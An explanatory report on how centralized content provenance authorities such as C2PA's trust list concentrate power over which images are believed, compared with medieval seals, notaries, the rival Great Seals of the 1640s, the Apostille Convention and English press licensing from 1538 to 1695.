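# Power concentration risks of centralized content provenance authorities

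## What a provenance authority does and where its power lies

Content provenance is the recorded origin and editing history of a photograph, video, sound recording or document. Generative AI has made convincing fakes easy to produce. In response, camera makers, software companies and news organisations have begun attaching signed provenance records to files, so that readers can check where a file came from and whether anyone altered it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. It calls its records Content Credentials. No government backs the standard, as Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues point out in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), an independent security study.

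Software can check a digital signature mathematically, but someone has to decide whose signatures to trust and build that decision into the software. A provenance authority makes such decisions on other people's behalf. It may issue credentials, keep the list of accepted issuers, or revoke credentials it has granted. If most people come to judge pictures by their credentials, whoever controls the credentials has some control over what those people believe.

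### One photograph, from camera to reader

The system relies on hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file into a short code, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different code, as Udit explains in *Who took this photo?* (2026). To create a digital signature, the owner signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the secret key made the signature and that the file has not changed since.

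Suppose a photojournalist photographs police at a protest with a camera that supports Content Credentials. (Reuters and Canon tested such a system in Ukraine in March and April 2023.) In an example from C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, the camera creates a record containing details about itself, a thumbnail and hashes that tie the record to the image. It then signs the record and stores it in the image file. The manufacturer is the first to control whether a picture can be signed, because it chooses which models support signing, and a photographer with an older camera that doesn't support it will have only unsigned pictures.

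The signature shows that a certain key signed the file, but a reader also needs to know whose key it was. The manufacturer therefore applies to a certificate authority for a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person, company or product. The authority can refuse to issue or renew the certificate.

Anyone can set up a certificate authority, so the checking program carries a trust list of the ones it accepts by default. C2PA keeps the main list and sets its admission rules. C2PA's January 2026 specification requires every checking program to accept the authorities on that list and allows it to accept others. The list keeper can remove an authority by setting an end date, after which programs no longer accept new signatures from any camera that authority certified. They still accept a picture with a trusted time-stamp from before that date. If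 a picture has no such time-stamp, the program uses the date of the check instead, so it stops accepting the picture once the end date passes, perhaps years after publication.

Time-stamps come from another outside party, which receives a hash and returns a signed date. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that publishes tools for Content Credentials, likens this party to a notary service. Without a time-stamp, a file can later fail its checks even if nobody has altered it. Golaszewski and colleagues found that this happened to an image from a pilot scheme of Arizona's Secretary of State. The image passed its checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later.

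At the newspaper, a picture editor crops the photograph. Her editing program checks the camera's record, notes the result, places the old record inside a new one and signs it. Readers then depend on that note, because the uncropped original does not usually travel with the file and, as C2PA acknowledges, nobody can test the camera's hash again without it. If her program does not support Content Credentials, the crop breaks the match between the picture and its record.

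Then the newspaper posts the picture on social media. C2PA doesn't stop anyone from removing the record, and many platforms remove it when they compress an upload. According to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026), a photograph signed by a Leica camera loses its record as soon as it is uploaded to most social platforms. One remedy is a watermark, a signal hidden in the image that a matching detector can read and use to find a stored copy of the record. Whoever runs the detector or stores the records then also has some power over the picture.

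Finally, a reader opens the photograph in a checking program. C2PA defines three results. A record is Well-Formed if it follows the format. It is Valid if the signature also matches, the certificate was in date, and the program knows of no revocation. It is Trusted if the certificate also leads back to an accepted authority. Under these definitions, a picture can be Valid but not Trusted if it is intact but its signer's certificate does not lead back to an accepted authority. Yet under the step-by-step procedure in the same specification, the program rejects a claim when it cannot trace the certificate to such an authority. The result readers see in that case depends on how the program's maker resolved this inconsistency.

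Checking programs can give contradictory results for the same image. Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-made image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues ran the image through two checkers that count as conforming under C2PA's programme. Adobe's checker reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation.

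### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature can verify a file's history, but not whether the scene it shows is genuine. If actors had played the police and the protesters, the camera would have signed the picture in the same way. Signed material can also be presented misleadingly. Udit imagines someone sharing a properly signed photograph of a protest organiser with the false claim that she is a paid agitator. In another of Udit's examples, a signed speech is cut to the fifteen seconds in which a politician quotes an opponent's view before rebutting it.

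C2PA acknowledges that provenance alone "cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". But in its glossary, "authenticity" means that software can confirm nobody has tampered with certain facts about a file, while a reader who sees the word beside a news photograph will probably take it to mean that the event happened. Golaszewski and colleagues add that promotional material and public statements by the system's advocates have sometimes overstated what it delivers. People can therefore give a list keeper more credit than its knowledge supports.

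### Five powers over a picture

The chain contains five separate powers, which different bodies can hold. How many powers one body holds matters as much as how strong each one is.

The power to admit signers affects many people at once. C2PA accepts certificate authorities, which approve products, and nobody in the process reviews individual photographers. One refusal near the top of this chain can shut out thousands of people who never applied themselves.

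Someone must also decide what the record contains. C2PA (2025) requires every record to include a list of the actions performed on the file and the hash that binds the record to the file. The photographer's name is optional. That matters a great deal to the journalist in Belarus whom Udit describes, because her phone signs every protest photograph and so produces evidence against her. Even if C2PA keeps the name optional, a platform or a government could require it.

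Revocation means withdrawing a certificate or signature so that checking programs stop accepting it. Every signing system needs it, because thieves steal keys and cameras turn out to have flaws. But a revoker acting in bad faith could use it to discredit everything a news agency signs from then on, along with any earlier picture that lacks a time-stamp. This power is limited at present because C2PA makes it optional for a checking program to confirm online with the issuer that a certificate is still valid. Golaszewski and colleagues want strict checks, since without them a forger can keep using a compromised key. Their security argument is hard to rebut, but strict checks would also make a wrongful revocation take effect everywhere at once.

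Few readers are likely to open a separate checking program. Most will see only the badge or warning an app places beside the picture, and the company behind the app controls that display. Under C2PA's rules, a program should not show the contents of a record that fails its checks, and must add a warning if it does. The rules also allow an app to show no credentials at all.

The fifth power is seeing who checks what. An online query about a certificate can reveal which picture somebody is looking at, so C2PA made the query optional. Records stored on a remote server carry a similar risk. C2PA warns that an attacker who runs the server could log viewers' internet addresses, which could put lives at risk in countries that prosecute people for viewing certain material. It also describes how an attacker could frame someone by hiding a reference to a banned image inside a harmless one. Checking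 programs could avoid the certificate query by downloading the full list of revoked certificates. C2PA ruled that out because the lists are large, but Golaszewski and colleagues think it would protect privacy better.

In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, the internet engineer Mark Nottingham writes that an unavoidable third party has a "panopticon effect" when it can observe behaviour and a "chokepoint effect" when it can shape or deny that behaviour. A phone maker that builds the camera, arranges its certificates and supplies the app in which people view pictures could have both effects.

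### Epistemic authority

Control over credentials becomes control over belief only if people defer to the credentials. Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* examines this kind of deference. According to Baril's review, Zagzebski counts someone as an epistemic authority in a domain if a conscientious person would let them stand in for her in getting at the truth there. The authority's belief then replaces that person's other reasons instead of adding to them, a condition called preemption. The deference is also independent of content, so if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe the opposite too. Zagzebski holds that even a thermometer can be an authority in this sense, so a checking program presumably can too.

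Provenance badges fit the description fairly well. C2PA approves a certificate authority long before the photograph exists and never sees the picture, so its approval is about as independent of content as possible. Readers are sensible to defer to C2PA on whether a key belongs to a Nikon camera, since few could find out on their own. The danger is that they will also defer to it on whether the scene happened as the caption says, which C2PA has no knowledge of.

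*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) criticizes preemption, arguing that replacing all of one's earlier reasons with the authority's belief gives problematic results. The same objection applies to provenance signatures: a reader who knows the street in a signed image, and notices a shop that closed years ago, should not discard what she knows because the signature is valid.

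A looser definition of epistemic authority is enough for judging provenance systems. A person or body has it when others accept their word about what is authentic without checking for themselves, whether or not that trust has been earned. How much power this gives depends on how much recordings matter. Rini, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that people can reasonably trust one another's testimony partly because a recording might turn up and expose a lie. If so, a body that decides which recordings count also has leverage over what witnesses say. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, denies that recordings have this special role and holds that deepfakes do not trump all other evidence. The importance of recordings probably varies with the event. A signed photograph matters more as evidence of a beating with one witness than of a march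 with ten thousand.

Epistemic authority is concentrated when few bodies hold it, people have no practical exit, and those who are refused have no appeal. Exit is the hardest of these to judge. C2PA recommends that checking programs let users add further trust lists, and it permits a private "address book" of signers the user trusts. These options let a reader trust signers outside the default list, but they do little for a photojournalist who has been refused, because she would need all her readers to use them. Even a hundred competing lists offer little choice if every phone comes with the same one. An appeal requires the refusing body to give a reason and someone else to hear the case. A sole list keeper with a working appeals process is still powerful, but it is answerable for its decisions.

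### Three designs and three tests

In a centralized design, one body decides whose signatures count for everyone. In a federated design, several bodies each keep a list and recognise one another under agreed rules. In a decentralized design, each reader or community chooses whom to trust. C2PA's system is closer to the centralized design, with a compulsory common list and other optional ones.

A system designed to be decentralized can become centralized in practice. Email is federated, but fighting spam has made running a mail server so burdensome that most of the work has moved to large providers. Nottingham observes that a small server has little recourse when a large one rejects its mail. He also finds that efforts to decentralize a function often just move the centralization elsewhere, for instance into the function's governance.

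This report compares the designs by their exposure to capture and censorship and by their resilience. Capture happens when an outside interest, public or private, gains control of an authority's decisions. Nottingham considers oversight bodies inherently vulnerable to capture by those they govern, which here would be the companies whose cameras and software need approval. In this context, censorship means suppressing or discrediting content by refusing, revoking or hiding its credential, even if the content itself stays online. Resilience is how well a system keeps working and recovers when a key, organisation or algorithm fails.

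No design is inherently the most resilient. A large central operator can spend more on staying available, but its faults affect more users, and a decentralized system may react slowly to a problem that affects all of it. The tests also conflict, because a central body that can disable a stolen key everywhere within minutes can do the same to a newspaper's key.

### Attesting and licensing

C2PA built its system to attest to who made something, not to license its publication. Participation is voluntary, and a credential does not restrict who may open or copy a file. C2PA also says it does not intend to create a two-tier system in which people trust uncredentialed media less across the board, but its answer to whether to distrust such media begins with "Maybe".

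Readers could turn attestation into something close to a licence without anyone planning it. Hyperdimensional's *Deepfakes and the Art of the Possible* predicts that people will, over time, assume AI made anything they cannot verify as real. A photojournalist without a certificate could still publish, but she would struggle to be believed, so refusing her a certificate would have much the same effect as refusing her a licence.

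Laws can require provenance information more directly. C2PA's list of intended uses includes complying with a law that requires advertisers and social media influencers to disclose when they have retouched a body. Credentials would make it easy to comply and easy for the government to check. The law has a benign aim and covers a narrow class of images, but it makes a declaration about an image's history a condition of publishing it legally.

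A credential remains a statement about origin as long as platforms carry unsigned pictures and readers judge them on other evidence. If platforms refuse unsigned pictures or a law forbids them, the list keeper is in effect issuing permits. In April 2026 that was still some way off, if only because most social platforms were stripping the provenance records from signed pictures, so they looked the same as unsigned ones.

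## Seals and notaries in medieval and early modern Europe

Medieval Europeans authenticated documents in two main ways. The owner of a seal could press it into wax on the document, or a notary, a trained official, could write the document and vouch for it with his personal sign. Either way, a stranger far away had to decide whose mark to accept. Kings, popes, emperors and the English Parliament all claimed the right to decide which marks people should accept, and their claims sometimes conflicted.

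### How a seal authenticated a document

A seal matrix was an engraved die, usually of metal. Its owner pressed it into warm wax, which hardened into a raised image with the owner's name or title around the edge. On important documents, the wax hung from the parchment on a strip or cord. The matrix served the same purpose as the secret key in a digital signature. Anyone who held it could seal anything in the owner's name, and the wax did not show who had pressed it.

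The English king's Great Seal authenticated writs, pardons and grants of land and office, so a sworn officer, the Lord Chancellor or Lord Keeper, guarded it. When a bishop died, his officers commonly broke his seal matrix so that nobody could keep using it.

Unlike a digital signature, a wax seal was not tied to the words of the document, so a forger could cut a genuine seal off one document and attach it to another, or scrape away the ink and write new terms above the old seal. The reader also had to know what a genuine impression looked like. Lawmakers tried to compensate by deterring forgers with harsh penalties. In the Treason Act 1351, the English Parliament classed counterfeiting the Great Seal as high treason, alongside plotting the king's death.

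### Sealing and forgery spread together

Before the Norman Conquest of 1066, hardly anyone in England except the king is known to have sealed documents. By 1285 a statute required even serfs to have seals if they served on certain local inquiries. According to figures from the historian M. T. Clanchy's *From Memory to Written Record, England 1066-1307*, quoted in michaelgheller's piece of the same name, about 2,000 charters and writs survive from Anglo-Saxon England and tens of thousands from the thirteenth century. Clanchy thinks scribes may have written eight million charters in that century for smallholders and serfs alone. That number is conjecture, since nobody has systematically counted even the surviving documents, but even if it is several times too high, sealing was no longer limited to the elite.

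Forgery was common too, and churches produced most of it. According to *The evolution of forgery in the twelfth century*, Clanchy places its English peak in the century after the Conquest, when old Benedictine monasteries had to convince the Norman newcomers of their ancient rights. Many houses had probably received their land by spoken gift or had lost the charter, so the need for written proof gave even honest owners a reason to forge it. Clanchy argues that the monasteries' forgers often believed they were putting a true claim into the form the new rulers would accept.

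Seals did not stop forgers. Somebody at Oseney Abbey in Oxford forged a charter in the name of Geoffrey de Ivri, who may never have existed, confirming gifts to the abbey. Medieval Writing's *Forged Charters (3)* suggests that the monks copied the seal of a man with a similar name.

People had other ways of checking documents. Many deeds name the place where the parties made them, and the University of Nottingham points out that this could expose a forgery if other evidence put one of the parties elsewhere. Two parties could also write an agreement twice on one sheet and cut it apart along a wavy line. Each kept a half, and in a dispute they fitted the halves together. This needed no outside authority but was of little use to anyone who held neither half. From 1199 the royal chancery, the king's writing office, kept copies of outgoing charters on rolls so officials could look up a suspicious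 one.

### The Donation of Constantine

In the Donation of Constantine, the most famous medieval forgery, the fourth-century Roman emperor Constantine appears to grant Pope Sylvester I authority over Rome, Italy and the western empire. The document was forged, probably in the eighth century, and later popes cited it to support their claims to rule.

In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla showed from the wording of the Donation of Constantine that the emperor could not have written it. The text calls Roman officials satraps, a title for Persian governors. It refers to Constantinople as the seat of a patriarch, though at the document's purported date the city had neither that name nor a patriarch. It describes the emperor's diadem as gold set with gems, where Valla expected a band of cloth. He also asked why no historian had recorded a pope taking possession of half an empire.

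Valla judged the document by its content, so he did not need to examine a seal, and Rome's endorsement could not refute his argument. But his proof was accepted slowly. It circulated mainly in manuscript until German critics of the papacy printed it in the late 1510s. The Church put it on its index of forbidden books in 1559, and the Catholic historian Cesare Baronius conceded that the document was forged only around 1600. Valla had protection that most critics lacked, because his employer, King Alfonso of Aragon, was fighting the Pope over Naples.

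### Two Great Seals, 1642 to 1660

Valla's method could expose a forged document, but it could not settle who had the right to use a genuine seal. England faced that question in the 1640s, when Charles I and Parliament went to war.

In May 1642 Charles I decided to move the next law term, the sitting of the central courts, from Westminster to York. In an order printed as *Die Martis, 17. Maii. 1642*, the House of Lords declared the move illegal and forbade the Lord Keeper, Edward Littleton, to issue the writs for it. Five days later Littleton left Parliament without permission and took the Great Seal to the King.

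The *Ordinance for making a New Great Seal, and for annulling the King's* of 10 November 1643 (reprinted 1911, British History Online) gives Parliament's account of what followed. Members complained that the King's side had used the seal to raise troops, proclaim members of both Houses traitors and give Catholics offices that the law closed to them, and that unsworn people had been handling it. The Lords' journal, also on British History Online, includes a complaint that Littleton, when asked to seal some writs, replied that a Mr Porter had the seal.

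Parliament responded by making its own Great Seal and giving it to six commissioners, two from the Lords and four from the Commons. At least three of them had to be present to use it, including one member of each House, so no single keeper could repeat what Littleton had done. From then on, Parliament would treat anything under any other Great Seal as void, and anyone who relied on such a document as a public enemy. It also cancelled some documents that the King had already sealed since 22 May 1642, including grants to people who had contributed to his war. Parliament thus treated earlier records more harshly than C2PA's time-stamp rule does.

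Charles replied from Oxford on 24 November with *A Proclamation touching the Counterfeit Great seal* (1643). He called the new seal a treasonable counterfeit under the statute of Edward III, declared everything issued under it void, and ordered judges, bishops and sheriffs to ignore it. Six days later the Lords ordered the commissioners to be sworn in anyway, according to the journal on British History Online.

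Charles complained that the makers of Parliament's seal had copied the look of his own. An official therefore couldn't tell from even a perfect impression whether he should obey the King or Parliament. A sheriff who acted on a royal writ from Oxford risked punishment as a public enemy, and one who acted on a parliamentary writ from Westminster faced the severest penalties the King could impose. In practice, a document's force probably depended on whether the courts and soldiers in a given county would enforce it, and its holder had to hope that the side that issued it would win.

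Parliament won, and in 1646, after Oxford surrendered, it ordered a smith to break the King's seal. When Charles II returned in 1660, nearly two decades of judgments and land transfers rested on seals that royalists considered forgeries. So many people had come to rely on them that cancelling them all would have hurt royalists as well as their enemies. The new Parliament instead passed an Act confirming most ordinary court proceedings of the period.

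### How a notary worked

A notary offered a different kind of assurance by putting his own name to an account of events, which he had often witnessed. *The Making of the Ragman Roll* (Davies, 2011) follows one notary, Andrew of Tong, through a large commission. In the summer of 1296 more than 1,500 Scots swore loyalty to Edward I of England, in over 180 deeds that carried their seals. Pope Boniface VIII later claimed that Scotland belonged to the Roman Church, and Edward's officials began gathering evidence for the English case. Between 1300 and 1306 Tong copied the deeds into three long rolls.

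At the end of one roll he stated that he had witnessed every act of homage himself and had written the whole text in his own hand, on 41 sheets of parchment sewn together. He had then checked it against the original letters, together with a chaplain and a clerk, and found eleven omissions. He listed each by sheet and line number with the missing words, so that nobody could pass off a later change as another correction. He drew his sign, an elaborate symbol that no other notary used, at the end of the text and across every seam, so that nobody could add or swap a sheet. These precautions tied the notary's mark to the exact text far more tightly than a hanging seal could.

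Tong also compared the roll with his protocols, the notes he had kept of the original proceedings. Notaries commonly kept such records in registers. If a client lost a document or an opponent challenged it, the notary or his successor could make a new copy from the register.

Davies describes a notary of this period as a "quasi-independent official" who represented an authority above any one kingdom. The King was answering a pope with evidence from Tong, whose authority as a notary came from the papacy. But Tong's income came largely from the King. He had entered royal service by 1298, was receiving £80 a year in 1300 and later got a pension for life. Davies does not suggest that Tong falsified anything, and the originals existed for others to check, but a reader in Rome had reason to keep in mind that the King paid him.

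The legal weight of a notary's document depended on the legal system. In *Notaries in England and Wales*, Shaw (2000) explains that in civil-law countries, whose law descends from Rome's, courts automatically accept a notarial act as authentic and as proof of the statements recorded in it. They can also enforce it like a judgment. English common-law courts relied on witnesses speaking in court and gave a notary's document no such status. In *Pryket, Pryket, Pryket*, Butler (2024) writes that judges on much of the Continent needed many notaries to take down testimony, whereas in England only the church courts worked that way. For everyday business, an English person could use a seal.

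### Who appointed the notaries

Popes and Holy Roman Emperors appointed notaries, often through delegates, and some notaries were appointed by both. In 1320 Edward II ordered that nobody in England should give credit to documents by imperial notaries, arguing that his kingdom owed the emperor no obedience.

The order does not seem to have lasted. The database People of Medieval Scotland lists John de Branketre, a clerk from the diocese of Norwich, as a notary by authority of both pope and emperor in 1359. The Scriveners Company's *History of the Company* records that around 1392 the Archbishop of Canterbury, acting as the Pope's legate, was appointing laymen as papal and imperial notaries. Medieval Writing shows that one member of the company, a London guild of legal writers, signed its book as "papal and imperial notary". Even after the king told his subjects to distrust the emperor's notaries,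 the title evidently remained useful, perhaps because readers abroad accepted it.

Henry VIII's break with Rome went much further. The *Ecclesiastical Licences Act 1533*, passed in March 1534 but dated from the start of the session, which the English then counted as 1533, let the Archbishop of Canterbury grant the licences and "faculties" (formal permissions) that people had obtained from Rome. The clauses still in force do not mention notaries by name, but Law & Religion UK's *Court of Faculties hearing in Cardiff* (2015) traces the Archbishop's power to appoint them to this Act. Before then, the Pope or his legates had appointed them.

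An applicant may have noticed little change at first, since archbishops, acting as papal legates, had been appointing notaries for well over a century. But the Archbishop's authority now came from Parliament and the Crown, and the Crown controlled it closely. He could not grant any new kind of licence without the approval of the King and his council. He also needed confirmation under the Great Seal for the more important licences, those on which Rome had charged £4 or more.

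Parliament complained that Rome's charges were excessive and unpredictable, and that its delays were costly for applicants. The Act required officials to draw up two identical books of fees, which any applicant could consult. The Archbishop, the Lord Chancellor, the Lord Treasurer and two chief justices had to sign every page. An official who overcharged forfeited ten times the amount he had taken, and half of that could go to whoever sued him.

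Applicants also gained an appeal. If the Archbishop refused a licence, the Lord Chancellor could order him to grant it or explain himself. If the explanation was inadequate, the King could command him to grant it. If he still refused, he faced a penalty, and the King could appoint two other churchmen to grant an equally valid licence. This appeal clause is still law, though since 2006 the Chancellor of the High Court has had the Lord Chancellor's role. Few certificate authorities have a comparable duty to give reasons to someone outside the organisation.

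Changing the source of authority created a problem with older documents. Parliament let monasteries keep the privileges that Rome had already granted them, though Henry closed the monasteries within a few years. Many people kept using papal dispensations after the break with Rome, and in 1536 Parliament extended the deadline for most of them to the autumn of 1537.

The new arrangement was fairer than the old one on fees and appeals, at least on paper, but it left people fewer alternatives. Before 1534 an English applicant could go to the Pope's delegates or, in practice, to the emperor's. Afterwards there was one national authority, which appointed notaries throughout the British Isles and in the colonies, according to Archives Hub's *The Faculty Office*. Parliament could make the Archbishop's licences binding in the King's dominions, but it could not compel a court in Bruges or Florence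 to accept an English notary.

### Who was left out, and what people could say

Thirteenth-century serfs used charters, so the lack of a seal cannot have excluded many people by then. Illiteracy was a more serious obstacle. In a case of 1582, William Chicken, a tenant who was behind with his rent, offered his illiterate landlord, Thoroughgood, a deed releasing Chicken from "all demands whatsoever". A bystander told Thoroughgood that it covered only the arrears. Thoroughgood sealed it, but the deed also gave up his right to the land, which Chicken then sold. Although Thoroughgood had applied his own genuine seal, the court did not hold him to the deed, because a false reading had tricked him and he had not agreed to what the words meant.

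Scriveners, the professional writers of legal documents, could help people who did not read. According to British History Online's history of the trade, a scrivener who witnessed the sealing of a deed gave it more authority than an ordinary witness could. But clients had to pay for the service, and the profession restricted entry. From 1498 the Scriveners Company tested every apprentice's grammar. The first record of women joining dates from 1665. From 1801 anyone who wanted to be a notary in the company's London district had to join it before applying to the Archbishop's officials. According to Shaw, its members kept a legal monopoly of notarial work in the City of London until November 1999. One solicitor who was also a notary told Shaw that the old apprenticeship system was "one of the best closed shops in the world". Outside London in 1994, 52 notaries were women and about 1,050 were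 men.

This did limited harm in England, because most people never needed a notary. The burden is heavier in civil-law countries, where the law requires a notary for many dealings in property, inheritance and companies. Someone who cannot pay the fee may be unable to complete the transaction.

Neither institution had much control over what people could say. A seal made a grant or an order effective, but nobody needed one to publish an opinion. In 1643 the two sides fought much of their quarrel over the Great Seal in print. Charles used the university printer in Oxford, Parliament printed its ordinance, and the lawyer William Prynne wrote a defence of Parliament's right to make a new seal. The government's power over printing came from a separate requirement that works be licensed before publication.

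The seal gave a statement more weight. When Parliament complained of "foul and scandalous Papers" issued as royal proclamations, it objected partly because the seal had turned accusations against its members into official acts of state. Charles could have made the same accusations without the seal, but sheriffs would have had less reason to act on them.

### The Apostille Convention

Each country kept appointing its own notaries, so a document that crossed a border still needed someone to vouch for the notary who signed it. By the twentieth century the usual method was a chain of certificates. An official at home confirmed the notary's signature, a ministry confirmed the official's, and the consulate of the destination country confirmed the ministry's.

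The Apostille Convention, agreed at The Hague in October 1961 and in force since 1965, replaced that chain with one certificate. Each member names its own authorities to issue the certificate, and other members accept it without a consular check. Each issuing authority keeps a register, so a recipient can ask whether a certificate is genuine. More than 120 states now belong. The arrangement is federated, and designers of digital trust lists have since tried similar forms of mutual recognition.

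An apostille confirms the signature on a public document, the capacity in which the signer acted and the identity of any seal or stamp. It does not confirm the contents or give the document more legal weight than it already has. Shaw describes how English notaries were troubled by a similar limit under a separate European agreement, the Brussels Convention of 1968. Under that convention, notarial documents had the same status abroad as at home, and documents from English notaries had low status at home.

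Each existing member, rather than a central body, judges whether a new state is trustworthy. Members have six months to object when a state accedes, and an objection affects only the two states concerned. Germany objected to India's accession, for example, so the Convention did not take effect between them, although it did between India and most other members. A member that accepts a new state and later doubts its officials has fewer options, because the Convention has no procedure for expelling a state.

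## Printing licences in England, 1538 to 1695

From 1538 to 1695, English law usually required an official to approve a book before anyone printed it, though the rules changed several times and sometimes lapsed. For most of that time, the government relied on the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, booksellers and bookbinders, to help enforce rules that its leading members profited from.

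### The Crown and the Company

In November 1538 Henry VIII forbade the printing of any English book until his Privy Council, the ministers who governed with him, had examined it. For books of scripture, a bishop's approval was enough. Printers who held a royal privilege to print a book already advertised it with the words *cum privilegio regali*, and Henry now made them add *ad imprimendum solum*, "for printing only". Scholars have disputed what the added words meant. On one reading, he wanted to stop buyers from mistaking a commercial right for royal approval of the contents.

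The historian D. M. Loades judged that enforcement of the 1538 proclamation "fell far short of intention", partly because the Privy Council was overworked (cited in Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on Henrician Proclamation 1538*). The proclamation also gave the book trade little reason to help, since it did not protect a publisher's right to a particular title.

The Stationers had been a guild since 1403 and asked unsuccessfully for a royal charter in 1542. Mary I and her husband Philip granted one in 1557. It went to 97 freemen, according to the book-history blog post *world book heritage 39a press control* (2020). According to the archive's summary of the Stationers' Company's *Charter of Incorporation*, only Company members and holders of a royal licence could print for sale, and the Company could search for and seize illegal books.

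The Company then made its own rules, which required a member who wanted to publish a title to get permission from the wardens, its senior officers, and enter the title in the Company's Register. The entry gave him the sole right to print it, with no time limit, and he could sell that right or leave it to his heirs. Authors could not hold this right because they were not members.

Historians disagree about whether Mary granted the charter to secure censorship. Some point to the preamble's complaint about "seditious and heretical books" and conclude that the Crown gave the trade a monopoly in exchange for policing the press. Deazley's *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (2008) gives reasons for doubt. When the Protestant Elizabeth I confirmed the charter in 1559, she kept even its commitment to Catholic doctrine, which suggests that nobody treated the preamble as an instruction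 to be followed. Guilds also sought charters for ordinary business reasons. The doubters probably have the better case for 1557, but by 1586 the exchange of monopoly for policing was explicit.

### A monopoly in return for control

Elizabeth gave favoured stationers exclusive rights over whole classes of books, such as Bibles, law books, almanacs and schoolbooks. In 1577 other printers complained that about ten men held the most profitable titles, at the expense of some 175 others. Francis Flower, a gentleman outside the trade, held the patent for the standard Latin grammar and rented it out for £100 a year.

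The printer John Wolfe led a revolt against printing patents, insisting that anyone could print any lawful book regardless of the Queen's commands. He went to prison in 1582. Under the settlement that followed, he joined the Company and received a share in one of those patents. Within a few years he was the Company's beadle and was searching for illegal presses.

Others kept fighting the privileges. In February 1586 Robert Bourne told the Star Chamber, a royal court of councillors and judges, that the privileges left ordinary printers little but ballads and "toyes", and asked for a common-law trial of their legality. That May the patent holders replied in a petition to the Privy Council, arguing that nobody would pay an author if a rival could then copy the book for nothing. They added that heresy and treason would spread if every man could print, but not if "onlie knowne men" did. Deazley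 (2008), in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*, sees this as the point when the leading stationers began using the monarch's fears to serve their own ends.

Seven weeks later the Star Chamber gave them most of what they wanted. Its decree confined presses to London, Oxford and Cambridge and made owners register them with the Company. It barred new presses until the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London thought the number low enough. Company officers could break up an offender's press and melt his type. Anyone who broke the Company's approved printing rules now also had to answer to the Star Chamber. The decree also gave the power to license largely to the bishops. An earlier plan would have given that power to a board of twelve, only three of them churchmen.

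A Star Chamber decree of 1637 limited London to twenty master printers besides the King's. The text in Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637* lists them by name. Most could keep only two presses, and anyone else who set up a press faced the pillory and a whipping through the City. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and the controls collapsed. Journeymen, the trade's hired workers, opened their own shops and printed titles that belonged to their former masters.

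In April 1643 the Company, which had already worked with a Catholic queen and her Protestant successor, petitioned a Parliament at war with the king. *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643* (Deazley, 2008) examines this petition, which asked for strict licensers and secure property in titles and offered the Company's help in policing the trade. Parliament restored licensing that June, with licensers of its own choosing, and again required entry in the Company's Register.

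### One book under the 1662 Act

The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, passed two years after Charles II returned from exile, turned most of the 1637 decree into a statute. Suppose a London bookseller in 1663 wanted to publish a new history of the civil war.

A manuscript first had to go to the right licenser. Histories of the kingdom and books about state affairs went to a Secretary of State, law books to the Lord Chancellor or the chief judges, and heraldry to the Earl Marshal. The Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London licensed almost everything else, including medicine and philosophy, although the universities could license books for their own presses. These officials could appoint deputies to read everything, including the preface and the dedication. The licenser could demand two copies of an English work and keep one to check later whether anyone had altered the text, the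 same purpose a hash now serves in a Content Credential.

If the licenser approved, he signed a statement that the book contained nothing contrary to Christian faith, the Church of England, the government or good morals. He did not vouch for the accuracy of the history. The licence had to appear at the front of the book with his name.

The bookseller then had to enter the title in the Register at Stationers' Hall and find an authorised printer. The Act again limited the number of master printers to twenty, to be reached as existing ones died, with exceptions for the King's printers and the universities. The Archbishop and the Bishop of London chose replacements. Each new printer had to give a bond of £300 that he would print nothing unlicensed. He had to put his own name on every book, and the author's too if the licenser required it. Before the book went on sale, he had to deliver three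 copies, for the King's library and the two universities.

The Company's master or a warden, accompanied by a constable, could search a printer's or bookseller's premises at any time on reasonable suspicion and demand to see the licence. The King's messengers could do the same with a warrant. If there was no licence, they could seize the sheets and take the offenders before a magistrate, who had to jail them until trial. A first conviction barred a printer from the trade for three years and a second for life. The court could add a fine, prison or corporal punishment short of death or maiming.

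The Act also covered equipment and imports. Carpenters had to tell the Company before building a press, as did smiths before forging its ironwork. Foreign books could normally enter only through London, where customs officers had to wait for a scholar chosen by the bishops and a member of the Company before opening the packages.

### How many printers complied

Many books skipped at least one step. The bibliographer W. W. Greg, whose figures Deazley reports, found only about fifty official licences among some 1,600 Register entries from 1557 to 1571. The historian Cyndia Clegg estimates that church officials authorised 3 percent of entries in the 1560s, 7 percent in the 1570s and 42 percent in the 1580s. Greg thinks the Register lists between 60 and 70 percent of the books printed in London from 1576 to 1640.

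These figures do not show how much the system suppressed. A printer who left a harmless ballad out of the Register may only have wanted to save the fee, and Clegg thinks stationers believed they needed official approval only for religious, political and foreign works. She estimates that fewer than 1 percent of the books printed between 1603 and 1625 led the authorities to try to suppress them or punish someone for them. That low share could reflect a tolerant government or cautious authors, since a count of printed books leaves out any that people were too afraid to write.

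Determined opponents could get around the rules. In 1588 and 1589 Puritans moved a secret press from house to house and printed satires on the bishops under the name Martin Marprelate. One satire gave its place of printing as "oversea, in Europe, within two furlongs of a Bouncing Priest". Other printers used more believable false imprints. Before he joined the Company's leadership, Wolfe had printed Machiavelli in London with "Palermo" on the title page. The government could use imprints to identify law-abiding printers far more reliably than the printers it was looking for.

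Parliament had no more success at first. In its order of June 1643, it admitted that earlier orders had had "little or no effect" (British History Online, *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing*, 1911). So many people had set up presses "in corners" that nobody could find them all. Some stationers had pirated the titles of colleagues in revenge for informing on them.

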